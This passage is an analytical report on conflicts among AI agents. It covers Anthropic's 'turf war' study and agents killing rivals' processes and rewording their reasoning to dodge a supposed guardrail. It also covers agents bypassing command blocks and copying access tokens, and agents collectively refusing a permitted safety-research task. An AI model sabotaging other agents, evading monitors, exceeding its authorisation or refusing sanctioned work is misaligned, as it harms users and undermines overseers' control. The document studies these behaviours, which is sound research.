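The turf war was far from the exception, because the value of putting a Rust backend into service depended entirely on whether a Go or TypeScript backend was already there, so the values of the three could not be added together. The experiment also differs from Agrawal and colleagues' model in other ways. The model assumes a single human overseer, agents that choose at the same moment, and no communication. It also assumes that all parties receive the same actual payoff, so its agents disagree only about what is good for everyone, whereas the agents in the turf war had different instructions. Agrawal and colleagues expect settings with several overseers to be harder still.

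An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example closer to the turf war. Two countries each have an AI system for defence against cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat. If both wait for their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing the same as the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A Rust agent that stops to ask its user faces a similar problem, because the Go agent may take over the server in the meantime.

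This explains why agents might race to act before any human can decide. In the contest, the agents stopped racing and reached a similar result by agreement. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents coordinate on waiting, though they warn that agents might also misrepresent themselves. In the turf war, many of the agents that managed to communicate stood down and asked for a human, while some of the Mythos 5 agents used communication to organise a decision of their own.

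### Tests of later models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's safety and capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 came out on 24 July, three weeks before the turf war study. The multi-agent section of its capabilities chapter covers searching the web, writing programs and different ways of organising a team of agents. These tests measure how much agents can achieve together on a common task, which is useful to customers, but they don't measure what agents do when their tasks conflict.

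Anderson wrote in late August that, apart from those tests, the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses in a simulation. Claude models have lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in it. But those agents are supposed to compete, whereas the agents in the turf war had ordinary programming tasks and discovered the conflict while working on them.

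In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, dated 1 September, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. It also reports rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Both findings are relevant to whether an agent with root access would lock out a rival, but neither replaces a direct test with three copies of the model on one server.

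The card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that card, discusses part of its alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". The Opus 5 card had put its multi-agent tests under capabilities instead. The heading does not establish that Anthropic ran the turf war again, and the 98% remains a result for Mythos 5, which Anthropic has since replaced twice.

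## Conflicts nobody planned: the Mythos 5 mathematics agents and earlier cases

Two months before the turf war study, Anthropic had already used the phrase "multiagent turf wars" for a conflict that nobody had planned. The phrase appears in the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, in a list of problems that the company's monitoring had found in internal use and testing. A group of Mythos 5 agents had mathematics problems to solve, and many of them began killing (forcibly stopping) one another.

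### Several agents in one directory

The agents were independent, but Anthropic reports that slightly broken scaffolding sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, the folder where a program normally reads and writes its files. These agents then shared files, helper programs and rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send to a service in a given time. Many killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves.

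Anthropic does not say what set off the first killing, but a shared rate limit could easily do it. Suppose five agents share a limit of 100 requests a minute and each tries to send 40. Half of the 200 requests fail. An agent looking for the cause lists the running processes and finds four that look like its own. They might be leftovers from its earlier attempts, which programmers routinely clear away. The card mentions scripts that killed "duplicate" processes. If the agent kills three of the four, the total falls to 80 and its requests stop failing. All five could also have finished, more slowly, by sending 20 requests a minute each, but to choose that, an agent would have to know that the other processes were agents with their own work.

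Some of the agents tried to hide what they were doing so that nothing would stop them. Other agents were killing processes, but these agents believed that a guardrail, an automatic safety control, was doing it when it found certain keywords in their reasoning.

The guess was wrong but not absurd, since Anthropic does use automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, and the same card describes a classifier that blocks commands an agent has no authority to run. But the monitoring that found this case examined records after the event. These agents mistook other agents for a safety system and tried to get past it, while those in the turf war mistook other agents for saboteurs.

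The attempt to get past a guardrail is arguably more worrying than the killing. Anthropic writes that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic evasion of oversight. An agent scrambling to keep a process running may well fit neither description. But an agent that changes its behaviour to avoid an imaginary safety filter might do the same with a real one, and if it rewords its reasoning, people and monitors will find that reasoning harder to follow.

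### How rare it was

Anthropic observed this kind of conflict only once. It reports that several other problems on the same list, such as getting around restrictions to finish a task, occurred in less than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and that agents killed each other's processes even less often.

Those figures mostly reflect how seldom agents end up in the same directory by mistake. Someone who runs many agents on one machine needs to know what share of agents attack when they find others using their resources. Anthropic gives no number and says only that "many" do.

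The same list includes a failure between a supervising agent and its subagent. A person had told the subagent not to edit a job that was already running, and both agents had acknowledged this in writing. The subagent still cited an instruction from its supervisor as approval to edit the job. Putting one agent in charge of another removes the rivalry, but the subagent can then treat its supervisor's instructions as permission to do what a person has forbidden.

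### Scarcity without contradiction

Unlike the tasks in the turf war, the mathematics agents' tasks did not contradict one another. All the agents could have succeeded with separate directories and a fair share of the requests. Scarcity was enough to start a conflict, although the effects of the rate limits and the shared files cannot be separated in this case.

This makes the case more relevant to ordinary work than the turf war. Many people will run several agents under one account with one rate limit, while few will order three agents to rewrite one program in three languages. The fault is also easier to fix, because nobody has to choose between the agents' goals. An operator who notices it can start each agent in its own folder. Anthropic does not say whether any agent reported the fault.

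The mathematics agents were also more exposed to one another because they ran side by side. In the turf war, separate virtual machines made it hard for a rival to stop the agent itself. A killed agent cannot leave a note, apologise or propose a truce unless something restarts it. The card mentions no truces, but its account is only a paragraph long and might have left them out.

The mathematics case is better evidence than the turf war in one respect, because no researcher wrote instructions that set the agents against each other. But it is a single incident, with no published transcripts and no count of the agents involved. In August Anthropic wrote that behaviour seen in real deployment had inspired the turf war experiment, but did not identify that behaviour. The mathematics case may have been part of it, but the monitoring described in the card covered both everyday use and test runs,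 and it is unclear from the card which of the two produced the case.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic discussed the mathematics agents again on 14 August, the day after the turf war study came out, in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers posed by its models. IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic presented the case there as an example of destructive action in pursuit of a goal people had set, and that the company did not explain how the agents killed one another. The June card gives more detail.

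In the same document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". The rating concerns catastrophic harm, for example from a model that escapes the company's control or corrupts the training data of its successors. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February and kept that rating in an April update on Mythos Preview, but added that the risk was higher than for previous models.

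Anthropic said it made the change because it was more uncertain after recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) both attribute the change to those incidents, and neither attributes it to the mathematics agents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because of the uncertainty.

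Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness also fits the mathematics agents, which had no evident wish to harm anyone but killed agents that were in the way of their work on a mathematics problem.

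Anthropic's assessment does not easily cover harm of this kind. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company's analysis focuses on intentional harm, while recent incidents at OpenAI had mostly involved incidental harm. He is inclined to rate the overall risk "medium". Anthropic's definition counts a model's processing as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has set for Claude. The definition excludes honest mistakes. An agent that killed what it took for a stray copy of its own program may have made such a mistake, but one that tried to get around a supposed safety control had not.

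The same commentary gives reasons to treat the single observed conflict as a minimum. Claude models read a large sample of the company's internal use and flag suspicious behaviour. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tested categories it also removed most of the real problems. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. A conflict between agents may be especially easy to miss when a monitor reads only one agent's record, because that record shows just one program stopping another, which happens all the time.

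Outside scrutiny has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not establish what happened in the shared directory. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

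Anthropic also disclosed a case in which agents that shared a resource cooperated too readily. According to IT之家, researchers asked a group of agents to look for training data that could make a model misaligned and that human reviewers would probably not flag. The agents coordinated their work in a shared notepad. Three days later, a human supervisor looked into their slow progress and found that one agent had written in the notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. The others had followed its example and refused to continue.

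Anthropic called this worrying and warned of more serious problems if such behaviour became widespread. The refusal is easy to defend, given how the task sounded without its research purpose. The trouble was that the objection reached every other agent before it reached a person who could have answered it.

### Wikipedia's bots and *Agents of Chaos*

Programs undid each other's work long before they used language models. Volunteers on Wikipedia run bots, simple programs that repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues examined ten years of edits in 13 language editions and found pairs of bots that had reverted each other for years. Over the decade, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots about 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times.

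The counts exaggerate the amount of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker reanalysed the bots' edits later in 2017 and found that most of the reversions were routine maintenance. For instance, when editors rename an article twice, one bot may correct a link and another may later change it back, and both edits are correct when they are made. The real disputes came from owners who had given their bots incompatible rules.

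Even those disputes did not escalate. A Wikipedia bot does not try to explain why its edit disappeared, so it keeps reverting in the same way. An agent built on a language model looks for an explanation, which can help it discover that another agent has different instructions. But it can also conclude that a saboteur or a hidden guardrail is responsible and act on that belief.

The two-week test in *Agents of Chaos* produced conflicts and failures between agents of this newer kind. In one case, a researcher asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and they did so for more than a week. They also set up background processes with no stopping condition. Neither agent was hostile, but both kept using computing resources their owners were paying for.

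Another case did involve an attack on other agents. A researcher persuaded someone else's agent to adopt rules from a document the researcher could edit, and later added harmful instructions. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down, and it shared the document with another agent without being asked. This harm began with a person deliberately testing the system, whereas the mathematics agents came into conflict without such prompting because they shared a folder and had too few requests to go round.

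## Why the agents fought, and what the experiment can show

Scarce resources and contradictory instructions do not force an agent to attack. An agent whose work keeps disappearing can wait, leave a note, or stop and report the problem, and some of the agents eventually did. Anthropic has a tentative explanation for why so many attacked first, but at least one other explanation is possible.

### Anthropic's two factors

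Anthropic suspects that two things decide whether agents can resolve a conflict on their own. One is what it calls thoughtfulness, meaning that a model consistently considers what the other agents know and want, foresees how they will react, and lets this affect its choices. Anthropic attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider the goals of others, which kept them escalating in the name of their instructions. Both models settled about 60% of their runs by force, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*.

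Some agents had plenty of foresight and used it to fight, so a lack of foresight can't be the whole explanation. The Opus 4.6 instance that planned a false health check had worked out what its rival was trying to do and how the rival's watchdog would respond. But it seems to have missed that a rival with an ordinary task might be willing to stop.

The other factor is how a model uses its autonomy. Anthropic wants agents to make important decisions unsupervised, but also to stop and defer to a human, or otherwise resolve the conflict, when a situation is ambiguous. These aims can conflict, because the persistence that helps an agent work around a failed installation can also lead it to override another agent. Requests also carry unstated limits. Anthropic's example is "buy me new shoes", which implies limits on size, price and delivery date. Similarly, most people who ask for a migration to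 Rust would presumably not want it to proceed if someone else had been told to use Go.

Language models often fail to point out that two instructions conflict, even when they can see both. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.92% of replies. If both instructions were in the same message, the models usually obeyed the first one. The researchers searched for flags by keyword, which may miss some, and their models were probably much weaker than the Claude models in the turf war. But the turf war agents also had a harder problem, because each saw only its own instruction.

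Anthropic presents both factors as suspicions. None of its experiments changes one of them while holding the other fixed.

### Overeagerness

The rival explanation is that agents pursue their assigned tasks too hard. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines overeagerness as pursuing the user's goals through surprising and sometimes reckless actions, beyond what a reasonable user would expect. It distinguishes this from scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own. On this view, the Rust agent attacked because it put finishing the migration above everything else, and it might have attacked even if it had understood its rivals perfectly. Anderson expects the problem to grow as companies rely on more aggressive reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for getting results. Small mistakes in setting up a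 group of agents could then cause surprising conflicts.

Agents also overstep when they work alone and have no rival to misunderstand. Lim and Neo collect examples from developers' own reports. Mythos 5 got round a block on the `git` command by giving the command another name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, since an agent can complete its task and still do damage through steps the user never approved. In one example, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file.

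Agents evidently respect a written limit better than one they have to infer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks and roughly 7,500 runs. When the benchmark's researchers removed the sentence that told Claude Code what it was authorised to do, its rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The turf war prompts are unpublished, so it is unknown whether they contained such a sentence.

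Overeagerness explains well why every model engaged in sabotage. It doesn't explain as well why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, since Mythos 5 is one of the models with a record of getting around restrictions. Perhaps thoughtfulness explains more about how the fights ended than overeagerness does.

### A small game

A simple game illustrates the difference between these explanations, though its payoffs do not come from Anthropic's data. Two agents each find that another program has replaced their own. Each can either fight or stop and ask a person which version to keep. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

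| | The other agent asks | The other agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| This agent asks | 6 | 0 |
| This agent fights | 5 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other agent will ask. An agent that asks gets 6 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6*p*. An agent that fights gets 5 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Asking is better only when 6*p* is greater than 1 + 4*p*, which is when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.8, asking averages 4.8 and fighting 4.2, but at *p* = 0.2, asking averages 1.2 and fighting 1.8.

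Both agents do best if both ask. But an agent that mistakes its rival for a saboteur will put *p* close to zero, since a saboteur has no reason to call in a human. Given that belief, fighting is sensible. The attack then gives the rival good reason to lower its own estimate of *p*, so it fights back, which makes the first agent's low estimate accurate. Each agent ends up with 1, when both would have got 6 by asking.

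Recognising a clash of instructions can make asking the better choice, even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a saboteur never asks, while an agent with an ordinary task asks three times out of four. If *q* is the chance that the rival has an ordinary task, then *p*, the chance that it asks, is 0.75*q*, and asking becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds two thirds. A complete Go version of the program on the server, or a note explaining the Go agent's instruction, might be enough to raise *q* above that.

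Recognition will not help if the agent is overeager. Suppose it cares so much about getting its own version into service that defeating a rival that asks is worth 7 to it instead of 5. Fighting then yields 1 + 6*p* and asking yields 6*p*, so the agent would fight whatever the value of *p*, even if it knew everything about its rival.

The absence of a human has a similar effect. If nobody answers, two agents that ask get only 4 each, so asking yields 4*p* while fighting still yields 1 + 4*p*. Asking is therefore worth the risk only if someone is likely to reply.

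The game is much simpler than the experiment, which had three agents that could change course many times in four hours. If an agent benefits from asking only when both of the others ask too, and they decide independently, *p* has to exceed about 0.71 for asking to be the better choice. Peace is therefore harder to reach with three agents than with two, at least if they can't communicate.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

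In the game's terms, an agent that misjudges its rival has the wrong value of *p*, and an overeager agent values winning too highly. For an agent that never considers stopping, asking is not among the options. Researchers could test for each problem by changing one feature of the experiment at a time.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, where models sabotaged code or helped to conceal fraud. To judge why a model acted, they looked at what it appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar versions of the scenario. They treated the reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour. For the turf war, Anthropic has published a few lines of the agents' reasoning and no similar versions of the scenario.

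One altered version can be very informative, as an experiment by Lim and Neo shows. They took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI model continue each one in the user's place. In the continuation, the coding agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. The three models tested, none of them a Claude model, tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. They may have ignored a limit, or they may have taken the error for a broken setting and repaired it.

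Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, so the trouble with those two was mainly that nobody had stated the limit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it.

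An equivalent test of the turf war would add a sentence to each agent's instructions saying that two other agents have orders to migrate the same program to other languages. If the sabotage stopped, a mistaken belief about the rivals was probably its main cause. If it continued, overeagerness would be the more likely cause. Another version could tell the agents nothing about one another but say that they may leave the migration unfinished if they report why. If sabotage then fell sharply, that would suggest that the pressure to finish mattered more than the misunderstanding.

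The existing results only hint that a false belief kept the agents fighting. Agents that recognised the clash often stopped, but the study did not randomly assign which agents would recognise it. A more cooperative agent may be more likely both to look for an innocent explanation and to stop, in which case recognising the clash had less effect than it seems. The Opus 4.6 instance with the false health check also counts against a simple version of the false-belief explanation, since it planned to deceive a rival whose goal it knew.

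### What the figures measure

Anthropic built the conflict into the experiment, so Mythos 5's 98% and the other outcome figures describe only what happens once agents are in conflict. How often that occurs in ordinary use depends on how often agents with clashing instructions meet on a machine where they can harm each other, and in this experiment they always did. A model that always fights could therefore do less damage than one that usually makes peace, if it met rivals much less often.

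*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* likens the set-up to a stress test, which is fair. A stress test can show that something breaks under a given load. The turf war showed that current models, given a routine programming job and more power than they need, will attack other agents, apparently without being told to. Even one well-documented episode would have been enough to show that this is possible.

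The 120 episodes for each model are useful for comparing models. By a standard calculation, 118 truces in 120 episodes are compatible with a true rate of about 94% to 99.5%, so chance is not the main worry. But this range applies only to repeating the experiment with the same prompt, and a different prompt could change the rate much more. Lynch and colleagues make a similar point about their own scenarios, which they found by searching for set-ups that produced failures. A low failure rate for some model might only mean that they had not found the version most likely to make it fail.

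The agents may also have suspected that they were in a test. In one scenario used by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced this suspicion in 12 of 20 runs. Anthropic does not say how often agents did so in the turf war. An agent that discovered all three orders, each to rewrite the same program in a different language, might find the situation odd enough to suspect a test. The effect on the results is hard to predict, because an agent might behave better if it thinks someone is watching, or fight harder if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

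### The missing comparisons

Anthropic reports no version of the experiment in which the agents knew about one another from the start. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* provides the closest evidence. It gave pairs of agents tasks that required clashing changes to the same code, though a careful programmer could reconcile them, unlike the turf war tasks. A single Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks completed both in 62% of cases, while two agents unaware of each other did so in 16%. When each agent was told that the other existed, the rate was 26%, but the increase could be due to chance. With a shared file for messages, the rate was 20% or 22%, depending on how the researchers told the agents to use it.

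The result improved much more, to 56%, when the researchers gave each agent the other's task word for word and told them to communicate and solve both problems together. Knowing a peer's task therefore seems to help far more than knowing that the peer is there. But the researchers changed both the agents' instructions and their information, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. They also measured whether both tasks succeeded, not whether the agents sabotaged each other. Sabotage would have been difficult because the agents worked on separate copies of the code.

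In another part of the same work, the agents took turns on one copy. The second agent overwrote the first agent's changes in 30% of handovers when it could see the history of those changes, and in 15% when it could not. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the earlier changes with their own task and replaced them because they looked like incorrect attempts at it, not because they came from an enemy. Some of the turf wars may have begun the same way.

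A second useful comparison would give the agents limited permissions. If each could change the program but not the other accounts, none could lock another out. This would prevent some of the worst damage, but it might not produce more truces. Some agents negotiated only after one of them had won by force, and if none could win that way, they might keep overwriting one another until the time limit.

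Groups that mix different models could also behave differently. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so when a copy of Mythos 5 offers a truce to other copies, they are likely to accept. In the game, an agent that asks gets 6 if its rival also asks and 0 if its rival fights. Mythos 5 might therefore do badly against Sonnet 4.6, or it might learn to lock Sonnet 4.6 out permanently. One patient agent might also calm the others. We can't predict which of these would happen from episodes in which all three agents were copies of the same model.

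Finally, the experiment lacked a comparison in which the agents could reach a human. A quick answer to a request for help would make asking more attractive. In the game, raising the payoff for both agents asking from 6 to 8 lowers the necessary value of *p* from one half to one quarter. The benchmark in the survey on coding agents gives some reason for optimism. OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, took unrequested actions at substantially lower rates than Claude Code and two similar products. But those agents had no rival that could take over the server while they waited.

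### Criticism from outside

TechRadar asked four security experts about the study, and none of them was very surprised by the fighting. Seemant Sehgal, the founder of the security company BreachLock, called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have clashing goals and enough power to pursue them. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company Token, said the lesson was that intelligence, autonomy and excessive privilege make a dangerous combination, not that AI had suddenly become evil. Jeremiah Fowler was more concerned about speed, since agents could make thousands of decisions before a security team noticed anything unusual.

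Sehgal is right that some conflict was foreseeable, but its outcome was not. Every model received contradictory tasks, yet the results ranged from near-universal truces to frequent lockouts, so the set-up alone can't explain the difference.

Jacob Krell said an attacker could manipulate the shared environment until an agent interpreted it as hostile and did the damage itself, so the attacker would not have to take control of the agent. Anthropic did not test this, but it seems plausible. The agents in the turf war began to suspect sabotage after ordinary programming work by agents that meant them no harm, so a person who deliberately deleted files and stopped processes could probably provoke the same response. The attacker could also leave evidence that pointed to an innocent agent.

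Some critics doubt that such experiments reveal much about AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026), written six months before the study, contends that evidence of autonomous behaviour disappears once researchers disclose exactly how they designed the test. On this account, disclosure leaves only a set of specialised instructions, often with conflicting objectives, and a laboratory experiment meant to produce behaviour someone could call autonomous. The turf war did have conflicting objectives. But migrating a program to Rust doesn't require disguising a process as a system monitor, so the agents came up with that step themselves unless the unpublished prompts suggested it. The demand for full disclosure is a good one because the full prompts would show whether they did.

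Readers on Slashdot were blunter. Several dismissed the study as publicity, and one asked who would give a coding bot root access. Another replied that the research was meant to find out what agents do when they face apparent opposition. The charge of publicity is hard to assess. Few companies would advertise that their products write malware against one another, although the study does make Mythos 5 look much better than its predecessors. A sensible administrator might well refuse to give an agent root access, but others would grant it, so it still matters what agents do with too much power.

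### Human words for software

TechRadar's headline called the agents "paranoid", and Anthropic's own account has them waging a "turf war", apologising and conceding gracefully. Some critics think these words mislead because they describe people. In *The Ghost in the Grammar* (2026), which discusses two earlier Anthropic experiments, the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa objects that researchers project categories such as intention onto language models without examining whether those categories fit. Drawing on Nietzsche's criticism of grammar, she argues that because a sentence needs a subject, people who describe a model's output soon end up describing someone who produced it. Her more serious charge is that this affects the design of the tests as well as their interpretation, because researchers who expect a character with motives will write a scenario that calls for one.

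In the turf war, the model might have been continuing a pattern from its training data, without anything that resembles fear or a wish to win. Its context contained a task, a series of unexplained failures, and signs of unknown accounts on a server. Much writing about computer security starts from such a situation and goes on to describe an intruder. "Paranoid" is also a poor description, because other agents really were undoing the model's work.

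But the sabotage is observable whatever the motive. When one agent disables another's account, an administrator can confirm it without deciding whether the agent was angry. Someone who rejects every human term in the study still has to explain why processes died and users lost access. Lim and Neo also focus on actions, using an AI judge to check whether a specified one took place in each scenario, such as making a protected file writable. Anthropic's categories of force, passivity and truce also rest mostly on what the agents did.

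This reply works better for the findings about behaviour than for the explanations. Anthropic says the agents assumed others were "purposefully impeding" them. That is a claim about what the agents believed, and the published evidence for it is mostly text the models wrote. The claim can still be tested by changing what an agent is told. If an agent attacks when its context says nothing about the other accounts, but leaves them alone when a note explains that they belong to agents with different orders, then "it took them for saboteurs" is a useful summary of its behaviour, whether or not it has an inner life. If the note makes no difference, the phrase explains very little.

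## Agents building and searching together

The agents in the turf war had contradictory instructions, and the mathematics agents had separate problems to solve. Agents that share a goal have no such reason to get in each other's way. Anthropic's August study includes two experiments with a shared goal, one on searching for security flaws and one on building a computer game. The search went much better, probably because an agent could search well even if the others searched badly.

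### The search for software flaws

Searching for software flaws is easy to divide among agents. The simplest method is to assign each agent one codebase or file and let it work alone. Anthropic uses this method in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether agents that worked together would find more flaws.

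The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read). Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. For comparison, the researchers also ran independent agents without a forum and told each to search a particular part of the projects' core code.

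With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents, so the swarm looks three times as efficient.

The comparison is unfair, however, because roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories, and the independent agents had been told not to search there. If we count only the 133 or so flaws inside those directories, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. This slightly overstates its token use for those flaws, since it includes tokens spent searching elsewhere. But the figure for the independent agents rests on only 21 flaws, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on this measure.

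The swarm's main advantage may have been its freedom to look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Measuring what cooperation added would have required a third group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum. Such a group might have found nearly as many flaws, or the same few dozen over and over. Anthropic reports that agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It predicts that this sort of cooperation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching, which the experiment makes plausible but does not yet show.

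Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. The independent agents added only nine flaws to the swarm's 266, but those nine came from code that the swarm was also free to search, so the swarm evidently missed many flaws. It found 12 of the independent agents' 21, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, the 133 it found there would imply a rough total of 233, about 100 of which it missed. The true total is probably higher, because the flaws that two searches have in common tend to be the easy ones.

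The number of flaws found also depended heavily on the model. A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. Anthropic does not break down the counts by severity for either model, so it is unclear how many flaws would have been useful to an attacker.

### A fantasy game with up to 80 authors

Building a program together is harder because one agent's code has to work with everyone else's. To test this, the researchers told several swarms to create a text-based fantasy game that people could explore freely in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a shared codebase. The swarms ranged from 10 to 80 agents and worked for 12 hours. The researchers tried every model in the study except Mythos 5.

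The researchers also tried three prompts. The basic one told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The last made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that models have poor taste in this area and still need a lot of human direction. It is a little surprising that the CEO did not help, given how well lead agents direct subagents. Perhaps the CEO knew no better than its staff what makes a game enjoyable, and so had little to contribute.

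The models differed much more in how they worked than in what they produced. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, or about one per agent per hour. Few were merged into the game. They often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened.

The merged share fell as swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Some decline is natural, because 10 agents form 45 pairs that could clash over a file, while 80 form 3,160. Each merged change can also put other waiting pull requests out of date, and a large swarm has many more of them waiting.

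An agent can avoid this problem by never touching a file that another agent is working on. Its pull requests will then merge easily, but it will hardly have worked with anyone, so the researchers also measured how much code the agents shared.

### The code-sharing measure

Anthropic measures code sharing for one agent and one file as the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, weighted by the share of each file that the agent wrote. Anthropic gives no formula, but its description implies that if *w* is the agent's own share of a file, the score is the sum of *w*(1 − *w*) over all the files, divided by the sum of *w*.

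Suppose an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. The other agents' shares are 0.2 and 0.9, so the agent's score is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.28. This is lower than the plain average of 0.55 because the first file, where the agent did most of its writing, counts for more. The score is 0 for an agent that wrote every line of its files and 0.9 for one that wrote a tenth of each of 20 files.

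The measure has some weaknesses. If this reading of Anthropic's description is right, a file of ten lines counts as much as a file of ten thousand. Agents can also score high whether they improve each other's code or keep replacing it. Because Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm, a minority of agents that shared a great deal would not show up in the results.

Still, the results help explain the merged pull requests. The median Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept nearly complete ownership of its files. These models avoided the clashes that had defeated Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its pull requests while working on shared files, and its code sharing was high only compared with the other models.

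Human teams often divide up files too, and doing so isn't necessarily a mistake, but the parts may not fit together. One agent might write the combat system and another the shop, and both could merge all their work while using different rules for what a sword costs or how much damage it does. The mismatch would become apparent only when a player bought a sword and tried to use it. But Sonnet 5's games were also poor, so it's too early to conclude that more sharing leads to better software.

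The agents' similarity to one another may have added to the trouble, since many of them gave their work the same name in an early version of the experiment. The game has no answer key, so the experiment can't show how much worse the swarm did than a single agent would have.

### Why two coding agents do worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test by a group mostly at Stanford University, does have an answer key. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add a feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible but involve overlapping code. For example, both agents may have to change the part of a program that saves data, one to make images editable and the other to add backups. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two copies and run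 the tests for both features. For comparison, they also have one agent build both features alone.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work at once. But groups of three and four did considerably worse than the roughly 57% and 47% expected if the features had succeeded or failed independently.

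In a later version of the work, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine tasks out of ten under the constraints in which agents solved three, so having to split a task does not by itself explain the agents' failures. Nor does the difficulty of the programming, since the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

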